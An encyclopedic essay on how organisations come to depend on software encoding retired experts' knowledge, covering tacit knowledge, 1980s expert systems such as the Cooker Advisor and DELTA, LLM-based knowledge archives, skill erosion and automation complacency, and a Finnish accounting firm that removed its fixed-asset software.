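# Dependence on software that encodes the expertise of retired workers

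## How workers' expertise gets into software, and how dependence on it arises

When an experienced engineer, accountant or plant worker retires, the employer loses whatever that person knew and never wrote down. Since the 1970s, programmers have tried to preserve some of this knowledge in software, at first mostly as rules and calculations, later as models trained on records of skilled work, and most recently as archives that a language model can search. Younger staff then use this encoded expertise to do work that their predecessors did from experience. After some years, they may be unable to check or repair the software, or to do the work without it.

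The pressure to encode workers' expertise in software is greatest when a whole generation leaves at once. *Expert Mind* (Cervera, 2026), a proposal for preserving the knowledge of energy engineers, cites a 2021 industry estimate that up to half the experienced workforce of the major oil and gas companies might retire within a decade. Dependence can also arise while workers are still in their jobs. For example, a pilot can lose practice in flying because the autopilot flies most of the route. In both situations, the operator is the person who uses the system and answers for the result, and their unaided performance is how well they do the task without it.

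### What experts know but cannot say

Tacit knowledge is now the usual name for what a skilled person can do but cannot fully put into words. Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with the example of skilled cyclists, who usually cannot say how they keep their balance and may hold an entirely wrong theory about it. He explained this by a difference in attention. A batsman attends to the ball and relies on the bat, and he misses the stroke if he looks at the bat instead. People often cannot describe what they rely on in this way.

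Writing expertise down doesn't transfer it. To stay upright on a bicycle at speed v and angle of imbalance a, the rider must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/a. Polanyi (1966) gave this rule in *The Logic of Tacit Inference*, but nobody learns to ride by memorising it. He argued that instructors can teach skills because pupils discover, through their own effort, what the teacher could not say. Medical students can learn the symptoms of a disease from a textbook, but the list is useless to them until they have learnt to apply it at the bedside.

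A retiring worker who writes down their expertise will leave things out without knowing it. Readers also need some skill to use what is written down. Polanyi gives the example of a person who has learnt a driving manual by heart but has never seen a car. A retired engineer's rule book is therefore most useful to the colleague who worked beside them, and probably less useful to each successor.

An outsider who watches an expert at work may learn some of the expert's tacit knowledge, even though the expert cannot report it. Polanyi accepted that motion studies can identify muscular acts that the performer could never have named, although he thought such studies were always incomplete.

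### Rules, records and archives

The oldest method is to ask the experts. Knowledge elicitation means drawing out an expert's knowledge, through interviews, observation or records, so that a programmer can put it into software. For decades the usual product was an expert system, a program that gives advice by applying if-then rules taken from experts. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter that draws on work with the early chemistry program DENDRAL, describes the interviews as a dialogue. The programmer and the specialist name the relevant concepts and spell out how they relate, and the programmer slowly learns enough about the subject to ask sensible questions.

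Experts can leave out much of what they know when they explain a task. *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), a small study of surgeons, compared what three experts said while teaching an emergency airway procedure, a cut through the front of the neck, with a full list of its steps. On average, the experts left out 51% of the physical actions, but 71% of the clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions. Structured questioning raised the share of steps they described from 44% to 66%, which still left out about a third. The list itself came from interviews with surgeons, so it also omits anything that none of them could put into words.

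Interviews also tend to produce rules that leave out their limits. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that programs such as Mycin, a medical diagnosis system, mostly hold ready-made tactics rather than first principles, and often do not specify the limits of that knowledge. Newcomers cannot supply those limits from memory as experienced users do. According to *First generation expert systems* (1988), a review of elicitation methods, builders made matters worse by relying too heavily on textbooks and on experts' own accounts of how they solve problems.

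Training a model on records captures expertise without asking workers to explain what they do. The builder collects past cases, along with what skilled workers did in each, and fits a model that predicts the skilled response to a new case. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) came close to directly comparing what experts say with what they do. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert maths tutors and distilled a three-step guide to answering a pupil's mistake. Cho and colleagues gave 320 tutoring conversations, with replies written by novices and experts, to the language model GPT-4o and had it write its own guide. The model read the records in a prompt rather than training on them, but the raw material is the same. Then 456 people with no experience of tutoring maths answered pupils' mistakes using one of the guides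 or none.

Without a guide, the novices' replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' on a ten-point scale. The guide from the interviews left a gap of 0.43, and the best guide from the conversations left essentially none. The conversation guide's replies were more caring, but the two guides did not differ significantly on usefulness. A tutor's habit of first acknowledging the child's effort is the sort of thing an expert does every day and forgets to mention. GPT-4o did the main scoring, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check and other models gave consistent results.

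Records also have gaps, as the same experiment showed. The researchers could use only 122 of the 280 conversations they had set aside for testing, because the others did not contain enough information to identify the maths problem the child was solving, which the tutor had known at the time. *KUPAS MASTER* (2026), a technical report from a Shanghai company and Tongji University, describes similar gaps in industrial records. A record of a successful repair may omit the conditions that made it work, and rare but serious failures may be passed on only in conversation. A model trained on such records will be weakest on the rare cases, where employers most want an experienced worker.

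The newest method keeps the documents and interviews as they are and uses a language model to search them. In Cervera's design, an interviewer records the expert in sessions of 60 to 90 minutes and also films them thinking aloud as they work on real or simulated problems. Software transcribes the recordings, and a language model sorts the content into facts, decision criteria, warning patterns and lessons learned, which the expert then checks. When a successor types a question, the system retrieves the closest passages and the model writes an answer that cites them. Cervera reports no results yet, and concedes that experts who struggle to put their knowledge into words will leave a poorer archive and that the design does not capture what a team knows jointly. The checking also has to happen while the expert is still available.

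Searching raw files seems to help. In the *KUPAS MASTER* evaluation of 177 questions from the work of 20 practitioners, a language model scored 70.63 alone, 79.75 with document search, and 89.58 with structured cases that recorded what the practitioner noticed, why they acted, and when they would have stopped. The company was testing its own product, so the size of the last gain may be overstated. Some gain is plausible, because the structured cases include what ordinary files leave out.

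Retrieval can't supply a document's local meaning. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) warns that retrieved passages may be irrelevant or contradict one another. *Plant Memory* (2026) gives an example of misreading from 399 synthetic maintenance orders. A language model took the work type "Preventive" literally and classified wear failures as planned work. When the researchers let it overrule their hand-written rules, 99 failures disappeared from the data and diagnostic accuracy fell from 82.1% to 75.0%. The rules had an advantage here because the text contained nothing they weren't written to handle. Archives also go out of date. In *Factory Operators' Perspectives on Cognitive Assistants for Knowledge Sharing* (2024), a two-year factory study by Kernan Freire, He and colleagues, a worker said the plant's standard instructions dated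 from 2003 or 2004.

### Losing a skill and failing to check

Skill erosion is the loss of a skill through lack of practice. In *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026), hospital staff who plan radiotherapy describe this loss; one said of her AI planning tool, "I've gotten slower without it." Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work from the start. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper on medical training, adds mis-skilling, in which a learner picks up a flawed version of the skill and believes it is correct. Deskilling covers both erosion and never-skilling, though some writers, including Tsim and colleagues, use it only for erosion.

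*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) puts both processes into one simple model. Each task a person does alone closes part of the gap between their present skill and full mastery. With AI help, the same task closes a much smaller part, and the person loses a little skill through disuse. In this model, a novice who uses AI barely improves and an expert slowly loses skill, though both may still perform acceptably as long as the work stays routine. These are assumptions, and the evidence for them is patchy. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews the evidence and notes that surveys linking heavy AI use to weaker critical thinking do not establish that anyone's skill declined. It also cites an OECD synthesis in which several studies found that people performed better with generative AI but had no advantage, or sometimes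 a disadvantage, once researchers took it away.

Failing to check a system is a separate problem, which even fully skilled people can have. Automation complacency means checking a system too little because it has usually been right, as when a plant worker stops looking at a gauge. Automation bias means following a system's output against other evidence, or without looking for any, as when the worker reads the gauge, sees that it contradicts the computer and follows the computer anyway. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a current form of complacency, "approval fatigue", in which people who must keep authorising an AI agent's next step stop paying attention to what they authorise. Much of the older evidence comes from experiments on airline pilots.

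Labour historians use "deskilling" for something more deliberate than skill erosion. Harry Braverman argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that managers separated the planning of work from its execution, moved craft workers' knowledge into the planning office and handed back simplified tasks that cheaper, more replaceable people could do under closer control. In his account, managers intend the loss of skill, or at least welcome it. Skill erosion can happen without such a plan, even in a firm that wants to keep its experts sharp. Writers often blur the two. For example, *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) invokes Braverman for a study in which the share of participants who treated AI as normal for regular work rose from 19.0% to 65.2%, a change in habits that can happen without a manager redesigning anyone's job. The two can also occur together, since a manager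 may buy an expert system to save wages and workers' skills may then erode.

### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of how erosion and poor checking worsen each other, in settings such as chemical plants. It begins with the designer, who sees the human operator as unreliable and tries to remove them. But designers also make mistakes, which become a major source of trouble in operation. They also leave the operator every task they could not work out how to automate. The operator ends up with an arbitrary collection of duties, mainly watching the automatic system and taking over (or calling someone more experienced) when it goes wrong.

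Taking over from the software requires manual skill, which fades without use. An experienced worker moves a process smoothly to a new setting with few actions, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. After a long period of only watching the process, an experienced worker may control it like an inexperienced one. Yet workers usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than average.

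The operator must also understand the process to improvise in an unusual situation. Bainbridge argued that this understanding develops only through use and feedback, that people retrieve it easily only if they use it often, and that they will not retain classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day, monitored by people who had once run the process by hand, were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have. She did not measure this effect. Early success with automation may owe a good deal to people who learnt the job before it was automated, and the employer cannot easily see how much until they leave.

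Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is doing right now. Manual operators used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to step in without warning lacks this knowledge and must make decisions with minimal information.

Monitoring is no easier. Laboratory studies had shown that people cannot keep effective visual watch for much more than half an hour on a display where little happens. An alarm can be used instead, but then someone must notice when it fails. Making operators write a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy down numbers without taking them in. A deeper problem is that operators must check the decisions of a computer that their employer installed because it decides better or faster than they do. They can't follow its calculations in real time, so they can only ask whether the result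 looks acceptable, relying on the judgement that the employer thought inadequate.

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that is impossible. She also recommended designing automatic systems to fail obviously instead of masking a fault until it is beyond control. A simulator cannot rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest spending on human training.

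### The case for letting skills go

Many people would argue that societies regularly lose skills and are better off for it. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, gives the examples of gunpowder, which put archers out of work, and the printing press, which did the same to scribes. Both changes brought progress for society. On this view, losing a skill that a machine performs better harms nobody in the long run, and people can use the time it took to learn for something else. Janet Rafner, a management researcher at Aarhus University, told the magazine that the goal is for people "to move up the value chain", but she also warned that unchecked deskilling can erode what organisations can do.

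There is real evidence for this view. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tested industrial maintenance decisions. The average human respondent got 45% of 40 questions right, and the best got 67.5%. Seven of 29 language models beat the best human, but with so few questions none of their leads was statistically significant. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) concludes that a person with AI is often more capable than before. It finds some evidence that people become less capable when working without AI, namely one contested study of doctors, the precedent of aviation and some small or correlational findings, but it also finds a large body of contrary evidence from earlier technologies.

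But the comparison with archers is misleading for many of these jobs. Armies don't expect soldiers to use a bow when a rifle jams, but employers do expect something similar of pilots, doctors and plant operators, who remain responsible when the tool is wrong or missing. A skill is obsolete only if nobody needs it again, either to do the work or to check and update the software that does it. The optimists are right that keeping an obsolete skill alive wastes money. Mental arithmetic in a shop is probably an example, because a second calculator costs almost nothing.

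### Who or what is dependent

The remedy depends on whether the operator ever had the missing skill. Operators who have lost it can build on what they remember, and Bainbridge's suggestion of a short period of hands-on control in each shift is meant for them. Those who never learned it need teaching from the beginning, perhaps by people who have already retired, and may not know what they are missing.

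An organisation can depend on software even if its operators are skilled. It may have nobody left who knows why the program's rules are as they are, which cases they leave out, or how to change them when the law or the machinery changes. Switching the software off for an afternoon will expose lost or missing skill in the operators, but the missing knowledge about the rules shows only when someone has to alter the software or judge whether a strange answer is a fault. Abandoning the software doesn't bring that knowledge back. *AI Debris* (2026) uses the term "capability debris" for what remains after an organisation removes an AI system: too few skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and less confidence in human decisions.

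### A worked example

As a hypothetical example of the trade-off, suppose an expert working without a tool makes 500 errors in 10,000 decisions, and a tool makes 200. An alert operator catches 80% of the tool's errors, leaving 40, while a complacent one catches 30%, leaving 140. After some years with the tool, the operator's own skill has eroded, and without the tool they would make 1,500 errors, three times as many as the expert.

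In the bad case, the operator is both complacent and out of practice. If the tool is unavailable for a share f of decisions, total errors are 140(1 − f) + 1,500f. This equals the old expert's 500 when f = 360/1,360, or about 26%. If the tool is unavailable less often than that, adopting it still lowers total errors.

| Share of decisions without the tool | Errors while the tool works | Errors during outages | Total (old expert: 500) |
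|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 | 0 | 140 |
| 2% | 137 | 30 | 167 |
| 10% | 126 | 150 | 276 |
| 26.5% | 103 | 397 | 500 |

On the totals alone, the case for adoption looks overwhelming, since few employers would keep a tool that was down a quarter of the time. At 2% downtime, complacency adds 98 errors compared with an alert operator, while lost skill adds 20 compared with the old expert.

The average error rate doesn't show how concentrated errors are in outages. At 2% downtime, 18% of all errors happen in the 2% of decisions made without the tool, and at 10% downtime, more than half happen in the 10% made without it. During an outage the operator is wrong 15% of the time, while the old expert was wrong 5% of the time. The example also assumes that outages strike at random and that all errors do equal harm, and both assumptions favor the tool. Bainbridge pointed out that people have to take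 over when something unusual is already going on, which is when decisions are hard and mistakes are most harmful. At 2% downtime, the tool prevents about 353 errors while it is running, but outages lead to 20 extra ones, so adoption becomes a net loss if an error during an outage does roughly 18 times the harm of an ordinary one.

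## Expert systems built from retiring engineers in the 1980s

Around 1985, the Campbell Soup Company and the electronics firm Texas Instruments built the Cooker Advisor, an expert system for the cookers that sterilise canned food. One of the experts who worked on it, Aldo Cimino, was retiring after 44 years. The program became an early showpiece for the expert-system industry, but accounts differ on what it did. Oravec's *Canning Knowledge* describes it as a way to work out how long to cook the products, while a display text in the Computer History Museum's archive describes it as a tool for finding faults in the cookers. The museum's version is probably right, because it includes one of the program's rules, which diagnoses a broken valve.

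### From a rule to a diagnosis

The rule is about a valve with the label TCV-30. In plant notation, TCV usually stands for temperature control valve, and TIC for temperature indicating controller. The rule has four conditions:

- The cooker's symptom is a wrong temperature.
- The wrong temperature is T30, that of the intermediate cooling spray.
- The air signals into and out of controller TIC-30 are correct.
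- Valve TCV-30 is not open.

If all four hold, the program concludes that TCV-30 is not working properly.

The Cooker Advisor used backward chaining, starting from a possible conclusion and looking for evidence to establish it. Suppose the program is testing whether TCV-30 is faulty. It finds the rule that ends in that conclusion and takes the four conditions one by one. For each, a program of this kind checks whether it already has the answer, then whether another rule could supply it, and otherwise prompts the operator. The operator reports a wrong temperature, picks the cooling spray, checks the air signals at the controller and goes to look at the valve. If the valve is shut, the program reports that TCV-30 is at fault. If the air signals had been wrong, the rule would have failed at its third condition, and the program would have moved on to another possible fault, perhaps in the controller.

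Forward chaining runs the other way, from the data to whatever conclusions the rules allow. The Dipmeter Advisor, which the oilfield company Schlumberger built to interpret borehole measurements, used it. Backward chaining suits fault-finding, where only a limited number of things can break. According to the museum text, backward chaining also needed relatively few rules and was usual in software that sold for under $1,000.

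Software was the least expensive part of building an expert system. The Los Angeles Times reported in *A Chance to Try Artificial Intelligence at Home* (1986) that Texas Instruments sold a program for building small expert systems for $950. Larger systems took months to build and cost tens of thousands of dollars or more. The harder tasks were choosing knowledge worth that expense, getting access to the person who had it, and persuading people to use the finished system.

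The valve rule does not state the reasoning behind it. If the controller receives the right signal and sends the right signal, it is working, so the fault must lie further along, at the valve. Someone can learn that TCV-30 is broken just by answering the four questions, but they need to understand this reasoning to apply it to other controllers and valves in the plant.

The published rule also has two oddities. It does not specify whether the temperature is too high or too low, although a shut valve is a fault only if the valve should be open. It also ends by advising the operator to check the air signal, although the third condition already requires that signal to be correct. Cimino could presumably have explained both, but after he left, a puzzled plant worker would have had to find someone else who could.

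### A locomotive expert in 530 rules

General Electric had tried something similar two years earlier. In July 1983 its research laboratory delivered DELTA, an expert system for repairing diesel-electric locomotives, to the company's locomotive division. The field version was called CATS-1. Bonissone and Johnson (1983), in a paper for the workshop *Artificial Intelligence in Maintenance*, give a motive other than retirement. Staff in railway repair shops started with only the symptoms the train crew had reported, and inexperienced workers could spend a great deal of shop time on measurements and tests.

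DELTA had about 530 rules, which Bonissone and Johnson described as only "partially" representing the knowledge of one senior field service engineer. About 200 of them ran the help screens, leaving roughly 330 for knowledge of faults and repairs. Expanding the total to about 1,200, as planned, would cover more of the problem but still not all of it. Rhines (1985), who ran the Texas Instruments division that sold AI products, wrote more ambitiously in *Artificial Intelligence* that the object of an expert system was to capture all the knowledge of a person who had mastered a field.

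DELTA combined both kinds of chaining, as three of its published rules show. A session opens with fixed questions about the locomotive's number, model year and symptoms, and the program uses the answers to list suspected fault areas. If the fuel system is on the list, Rule 760 can establish a fuel fault when four conditions are met: the engine is idling, the fuel pressure is below normal (under 38 psi), the operator read the pressure from the locomotive's own gauge, and that gauge is accurate.

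The program does not yet have a reading it can trust, so it searches for a rule that can determine whether the gauge is accurate and finds rule 1270. Under this rule, the operator attaches a good test gauge and compares the readings. If they match, the locomotive's gauge is accurate, the conditions of rule 760 are met, and the program records a fault in the fuel system.

Through forward chaining, that new fact triggers rule 1460, which tells the operator about the fault and starts a search for the faulty component. DELTA's rules also have certainty factors, numbers between −1 and 1 for how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion. Rules 760 and 1270 both have a factor of 1, so DELTA treats their conclusions as certain.

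### What "Why?" and "Help" could teach

Operators could answer DELTA's questions with a single key for Yes, No, Unknown, Why? or Help. Bonissone and Johnson do not describe the reply to "Why?", but rule-based programs of the time normally displayed the rule they were working on. An operator who pressed it when told to fetch a test gauge would have learned that the gauge was needed to check whether the locomotive's own gauge was accurate. "Help" offered part classifications, repair procedures, drawings, and pictures from a laser video disk, including one of the valve where the operator had to attach the test gauge.

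A worker would probably learn some of the job this way. One who has looked up the valve a few times no longer needs the picture, and one who has to check the gauge after every low reading may learn to doubt the instrument before the engine, which is a good habit for any mechanic. But "Why?" could show only what was in the rules, and the published rules do not explain why a pressure under 38 psi is too low. The operator could also finish the repair without pressing the key. Most importantly, DELTA chose the next test, so a novice got no practice at making that choice, which is much of the skill in diagnosis.

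Bonissone and Johnson wrote that expert systems aim to transfer an expert's knowledge to other users, but they describe advice given during a repair. DELTA would guide the troubleshooter and enforce disciplined procedures, to save time and money. Other engineers treated teaching as a separate use. The same workshop included a paper on designing an expert system to train people to find car electrical faults, and Herrod (1988), in *Industrial Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, listed training separately from diagnostics among the uses of expert systems.

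No measurement of users' skill appears to survive for either DELTA or the Cooker Advisor, so nobody can say whether the programs left their users more or less skilled. General Electric planned six months of field tests for DELTA, but these were meant to check the accuracy of the rules and the reliability of the hardware. Testing the mechanics would have been fairly simple. After a year, the company could have had mechanics who had used DELTA and mechanics who had not work on the same faults without it.

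### Replacing Cimino

Oravec, a researcher on information technology at the University of Wisconsin at Whitewater, criticises Campbell for reportedly designing the system to replace Cimino instead of training apprentices. She also criticises the underlying assumption that expertise belongs to individuals whom a firm can "clone" or "can", since people also build up knowledge together. In *Expert Systems and Knowledge-Based Engineering (1984-1991)* (2014), she connects this assumption with the period's publicity, which promised thinking machines and "canned experts".

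Her evidence about Campbell's intentions is second-hand, as she acknowledges by writing "reportedly". But most of the objection holds whatever Campbell intended. An apprentice who had spent Cimino's last years beside him would have learned some of what he could not put into words. The apprentice could then have tackled faults that no rule covered and told the programmers when a rule was out of date.

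The strongest argument for the software is scale. An apprentice takes years to train, can be at only one plant at a time, and may also leave. Campbell could copy a program to any plant with the same cookers and have it available on every shift. General Electric could likewise use its program in repair shops, few of which could have a senior field engineer on hand. Even a program that covers only the common faults is useful when a machine breaks down at night and the only expert is hundreds of miles away.

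However, Campbell could have done both, using the program for routine faults and training a successor for the rest. If the reports are right that it paid only for the program, Oravec has a good point, because doing both became more expensive once Cimino retired.

Spreading an expert's knowledge also proved harder than sellers had implied. Nurminen, Karonen and Hätönen (2002), in *What makes expert systems survive over 10 years*, reviewed eight systems they had helped develop at the Finnish company Nokia. Nokia wanted one of these, a radio circuit design tool called RFT, to pass on experienced engineers' design rules to less experienced staff and to other sites. A prototype was relatively easy to build, but updating and maintaining the rules became a problem, and the automatic designs were too inflexible. Only the graphical interface, which let engineers draw the circuits themselves, stayed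 in use.

### How long the systems lasted

In 1986 the industry's prospects looked good. *Expert Systems Strategies*, a trade newsletter, counted 49 expert systems in commercial use in February and 138 in August, including DELTA under the name CATS. It estimated the true number at two or three times that. Staff at the chemical company DuPont had about 20 small systems running and were adding four or five a month, for problems they would otherwise have handled with memos and manuals. Later, *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use. Companies tend to publicise a system when it is new, so such counts are a poor guide to whether anybody still used it five years later.

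*Early Expert-Systems* (Gill, 1995) used a telephone survey to trace what had happened to a sample of commercial expert systems from a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third continued to thrive. This probably overstates the technology's overall success, because the catalogue left out the many projects that never reached users. In a survey of the largest American companies, reported in a newsletter, only 20% of some 140 systems were in the field.

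Most of the abandoned programs had worked, and Gill found that neither technical nor economic failure explained their short lives. The most significant factors were that users did not accept the system, firms could not keep its developers, the move from development to maintenance was difficult, and the organisation's priorities shifted. Losing the developers is especially serious for a system like the Cooker Advisor, because they understand its rules and the person who understood the machine has already left.

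Some of the abandoned systems may never have created any dependence, since staff who refuse to use a program can presumably manage without it. Others lost their purpose. Nokia used its DXCON program to configure several hundred telephone exchanges, and stopped when that line of business declined. These findings therefore do not imply that two-thirds of the owners lost software they still needed. The situation is more worrying when staff accept the program, the expert has retired, and the developer then leaves as well. Gill's figures do not show how often that happened.

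### Keeping the rules up to date

Rules often rely on the conclusions of other rules, so they are harder to edit than they look. Suppose General Electric had fitted a new fuel pump with a normal idling pressure of 30 psi. In the published rule 760, the old limit of 38 psi appears in the wording of a question to the operator. A maintainer would have to find every other question that used that figure and decide which ones applied to the new pump. Changing the test of whether the gauge is accurate could affect any rule that relies on its readings. Such edits would be tedious in a system with 330 rules, and one with several thousand would probably need a specialist.

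Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer maker, had this problem with XCON, a large expert system for configuring orders. KubeDojo's *The Second AI Winter*, an unsigned online history and so a weak source, describes how developers struggled to make rules fire in the right order. When one rule served several situations, changing it could obscure its original purpose. The designers of the medical program Mycin had such trouble tracing faulty rules that they added a second expert system to help, according to *Advanced Information Systems*, a set of university course notes. Many IT departments lacked the skills that expert systems required and were not eager to develop them, according to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*.

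Nokia developed MATIAS, a program for analysing farm loans, for the Finnish bank OKO. Most of the knowledge already existed in written policies and regulations, so capturing it depended much less on what an expert could recall in an interview. Even with these documents, the program needed a few thousand rules, which were hard to check and maintain.

MATIAS gave ordinary branch staff access to loan expertise. Nurminen and colleagues observed that the ordinary user of such a tool was "more or less blindly relying" on its results, and was neither very interested in examining the reasoning nor very competent to do so. They did not measure this, but the remark is more believable because they were developers describing a weakness in the use of their own product.

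Most of the other Nokia tools were for experts, who could correct a poor suggestion. Users of the company's project planner mostly arranged tasks by hand, even though it could schedule them automatically. Nurminen and colleagues concluded that expert systems do better when they complement experts than when they replace them. They also warned that a program with a narrow scope can become useless when a slight change in technology moves the problem outside its rules. The Cooker Advisor's published rule is very narrow, applying only to a single numbered valve.

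This is a problem for an employer whose expert is about to retire, because it most wants a program that lets a novice do the expert's work, and a novice is the user least likely to notice when the rules no longer fit the machine. Eight systems from one company are too few to establish that such programs fall out of use sooner, and MATIAS may still have been running some 15 years after its development began. A rule-based system at Westinghouse for diagnosing industrial processes seems to have lasted even longer, since *Early AI Diagnostics at Westinghouse* (2019) cites a 2015 paper on it subtitled "A 30 Year History". That system had a separate interface for the knowledge engineer, the specialist who writes and revises the rules, and keeping somebody in that job may well be why it lasted.

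## An accounting firm that switched off its fixed-asset software

When an accounting firm in Finland removed its fixed-asset software in 2015, its accountants struggled to do the work without it. The program hardly ever made a mistake, and a specialist vendor kept it up to date with tax law, whereas many expert systems of the 1980s fell out of use partly because their owners could not maintain them. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) reconstructs what happened from interviews. It uses pseudonyms for the firm (AccComp), the program (FAMSyst) and the staff.

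AccComp had nearly 1,000 employees, and one of its units did the accounts of other companies. This work included accounting for fixed assets, which are the buildings, machines and vehicles that a business uses for years. Accountants spread the cost of each asset over its working life, a process called depreciation. They must report depreciation in the client's accounts and to the tax office, under different rules, and can be legally responsible for errors.

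### The calculation nobody knew about

Suppose a client buys a machine for €64,000 and expects to use it for eight years. In its accounts, the client spreads the cost evenly, at €8,000 a year. For tax, it may deduct 25% of the machine's remaining value each year, which gives larger deductions early on and so postpones some tax. Each year the accountant must record the difference between the two figures and add it to a running total.

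| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Difference | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €8,000 | €16,000 | +€8,000 | €8,000 |
| 2 | €8,000 | €12,000 | +€4,000 | €12,000 |
| 3 | €8,000 | €9,000 | +€1,000 | €13,000 |
| 4 | €8,000 | €6,750 | −€1,250 | €11,750 |

After four years, the machine is worth €32,000 in the accounts and €20,250 for tax. The running total of €11,750 explains the gap.

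If the accountant forgets to record the difference in the first two years, the total is €12,000 too low. Forgetting the third and fourth years instead makes it wrong by only €250, because the two missing entries nearly cancel out. A small mismatch can hide larger errors, and a client with hundreds of machines has hundreds of these totals. Finnish rules complicate the work further by letting a company enter depreciation in its accounts but leave it "on the shelf" for tax, which requires an extra form, according to the first report on the case, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018).

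The accountant entered each asset's price and depreciation method, and FAMSyst worked out both sets of figures, recorded the differences and produced a report laid out like the tax office's own form. It also supplied answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask.

### From adoption to removal

AccComp adopted FAMSyst in 2008, when doing the work by hand was slow and errors were frequent. Afterwards, the accountants rarely heard from the tax office. The firm made one of them the "key user", who attended the vendor's training and passed on the lessons. The others could attend but didn't have to, and AccComp never assessed their knowledge. Amy, who had joined at about the time the firm adopted the program, often stopped listening in the internal sessions because she expected the software to handle any new rule.

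In 2015 senior managers at AccComp decided to run all accounting on one standard system. The new system had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to manage them in Excel spreadsheets. This required expertise that AccComp had trusted one person, the key user, to preserve. The key user left soon afterwards, unhappy with the decision.

The accountants had asked for some of FAMSyst's functions in the new system, but they couldn't list everything it did. One recalled that the planners dropped what they considered a "luxury feature", which turned out to be the allocation of depreciation differences. Some months after the change, clients and the tax office began asking why balance sheets did not match. Nobody had been recording the differences, and the gap covered two years, according to the 2018 report.

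AccComp had to call in consultants from FAMSyst's vendor, who traced the missing differences and produced correct tax reports. Donna, another accountant, said the firm would otherwise have faced sanctions. Carol, who ran the unit and knew fixed-asset accounting well, was surprised at how little her staff understood. When she asked where a number in a tax report came from, an accountant would say it came from the FAMSyst report.

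### How good the evidence is

The study is based on 25 interviews with 16 people: 13 at AccComp, two managers at the vendor, and an official of the national association of accounting firms. The researchers came to ask about automation in general and learned of the problem only when three accountants mentioned they were struggling. The story is more credible because nobody had chosen the firm to prove a point about lost skills. Firms rarely let outsiders study a failure of this kind.

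The evidence comes from one firm, AccComp, and only four of the people interviewed had lost skill themselves. The interviews began in November 2016, so everyone was describing the FAMSyst years from memory. The accountants also wanted the automatic functions back, which gave them a reason to emphasise how hard the work was without them. The dates are uncertain too, since the 2018 report gives 2005 as the year the firm started using the program.

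Nobody tested the accountants' skills before, during or after those years, so the errors after 2015 do not measure how much skill they had lost, especially as errors had been common before FAMSyst too. Some of the trouble might have occurred in any firm that went back to doing this work by hand. The best evidence of lost knowledge is that the accountants did not know the differences had to be recorded, which is a more basic failure than getting a calculation wrong.

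The case also involves both skill erosion and never-skilling. Sue had long experience of fixed assets and felt uncertain about the work once the program was gone. Amy had never done it by hand, so she had no such skill to lose. The 2018 report makes this distinction, but others who cite the case have dropped it. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) presents the case as evidence that experienced staff lost a skill they once had, which is true of Sue but not of Amy.

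### Four loops

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the case with a causal-loop model, a diagram in which arrows show how a change in one thing raises or lowers another. The model starts with the burden of the work, which grows when tax law is complicated or clients have many assets. Staff can reduce this burden by getting better at the work or by giving it to software. The researchers compare these options to treating tiredness with exercise and sleep or, more quickly, with coffee.

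In the mindfulness loop, a heavy burden makes accountants pay attention to the steps, keep up with the rules and check the results. Over time, this attention builds skill, which makes the work easier. In the shorter reliance loop, a heavy burden leads accountants to hand the work to the software, which lightens the burden at once. Both loops are balancing, meaning that they reduce the burden when it rises, but only the mindfulness loop makes accountants more skilled.

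The individual erosion loop is a reinforcing loop that connects the two. The more accountants rely on the software without trouble, the more complacent they become. They then pay less attention, so they lose skill or never gain it. With less skill, they would find the work harder to do themselves, which gives them more reason to rely on the software.

In the organisational erosion loop, managers become complacent too. Relying on the software frees staff for other tasks, so the firm performs better. Managers see good results and no problems, so they stop insisting on training. Staff then become even less attentive, their skills fade further, and they depend more on the software. At AccComp, training was voluntary and there was only one key user. The researchers add that professional standards, such as those in hospitals, can break this loop by forcing managers to maintain skills.

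Most of these links match what people at AccComp described. The weakest is the one from lost skill back to greater reliance. While FAMSyst was running, nobody tried to do the work by hand, so nobody noticed it becoming harder. By their own account, the accountants relied on the program because it worked. The difficulty appeared only after 2015, when the software was no longer there. Skill could still have declined year after year through disuse alone, without that decline making the accountants rely more on the software.

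The model doesn't quantify the strength or speed of any link, so it can't predict how many years of reliance are safe. Four practitioners at two other accounting companies found the model convincing and relevant to their work, which suggests that the problem is familiar elsewhere but doesn't test the links. A proper test would follow accountants' unaided performance over several years, in firms with and without such software.

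### Reliability and the explanations nobody used

Pressing F1 in FAMSyst showed how the program had processed an item, and accountants could export a spreadsheet of the calculation behind a figure. General Electric's locomotive program had a similar "Why?" key, but there seems to be no surviving record of how often mechanics pressed it. AccComp's accountants rarely used the explanations. Amy joked that the software was "so perfect" that she did not need to think about such things. Their team leader, John, said afterwards that they should have used the function more.

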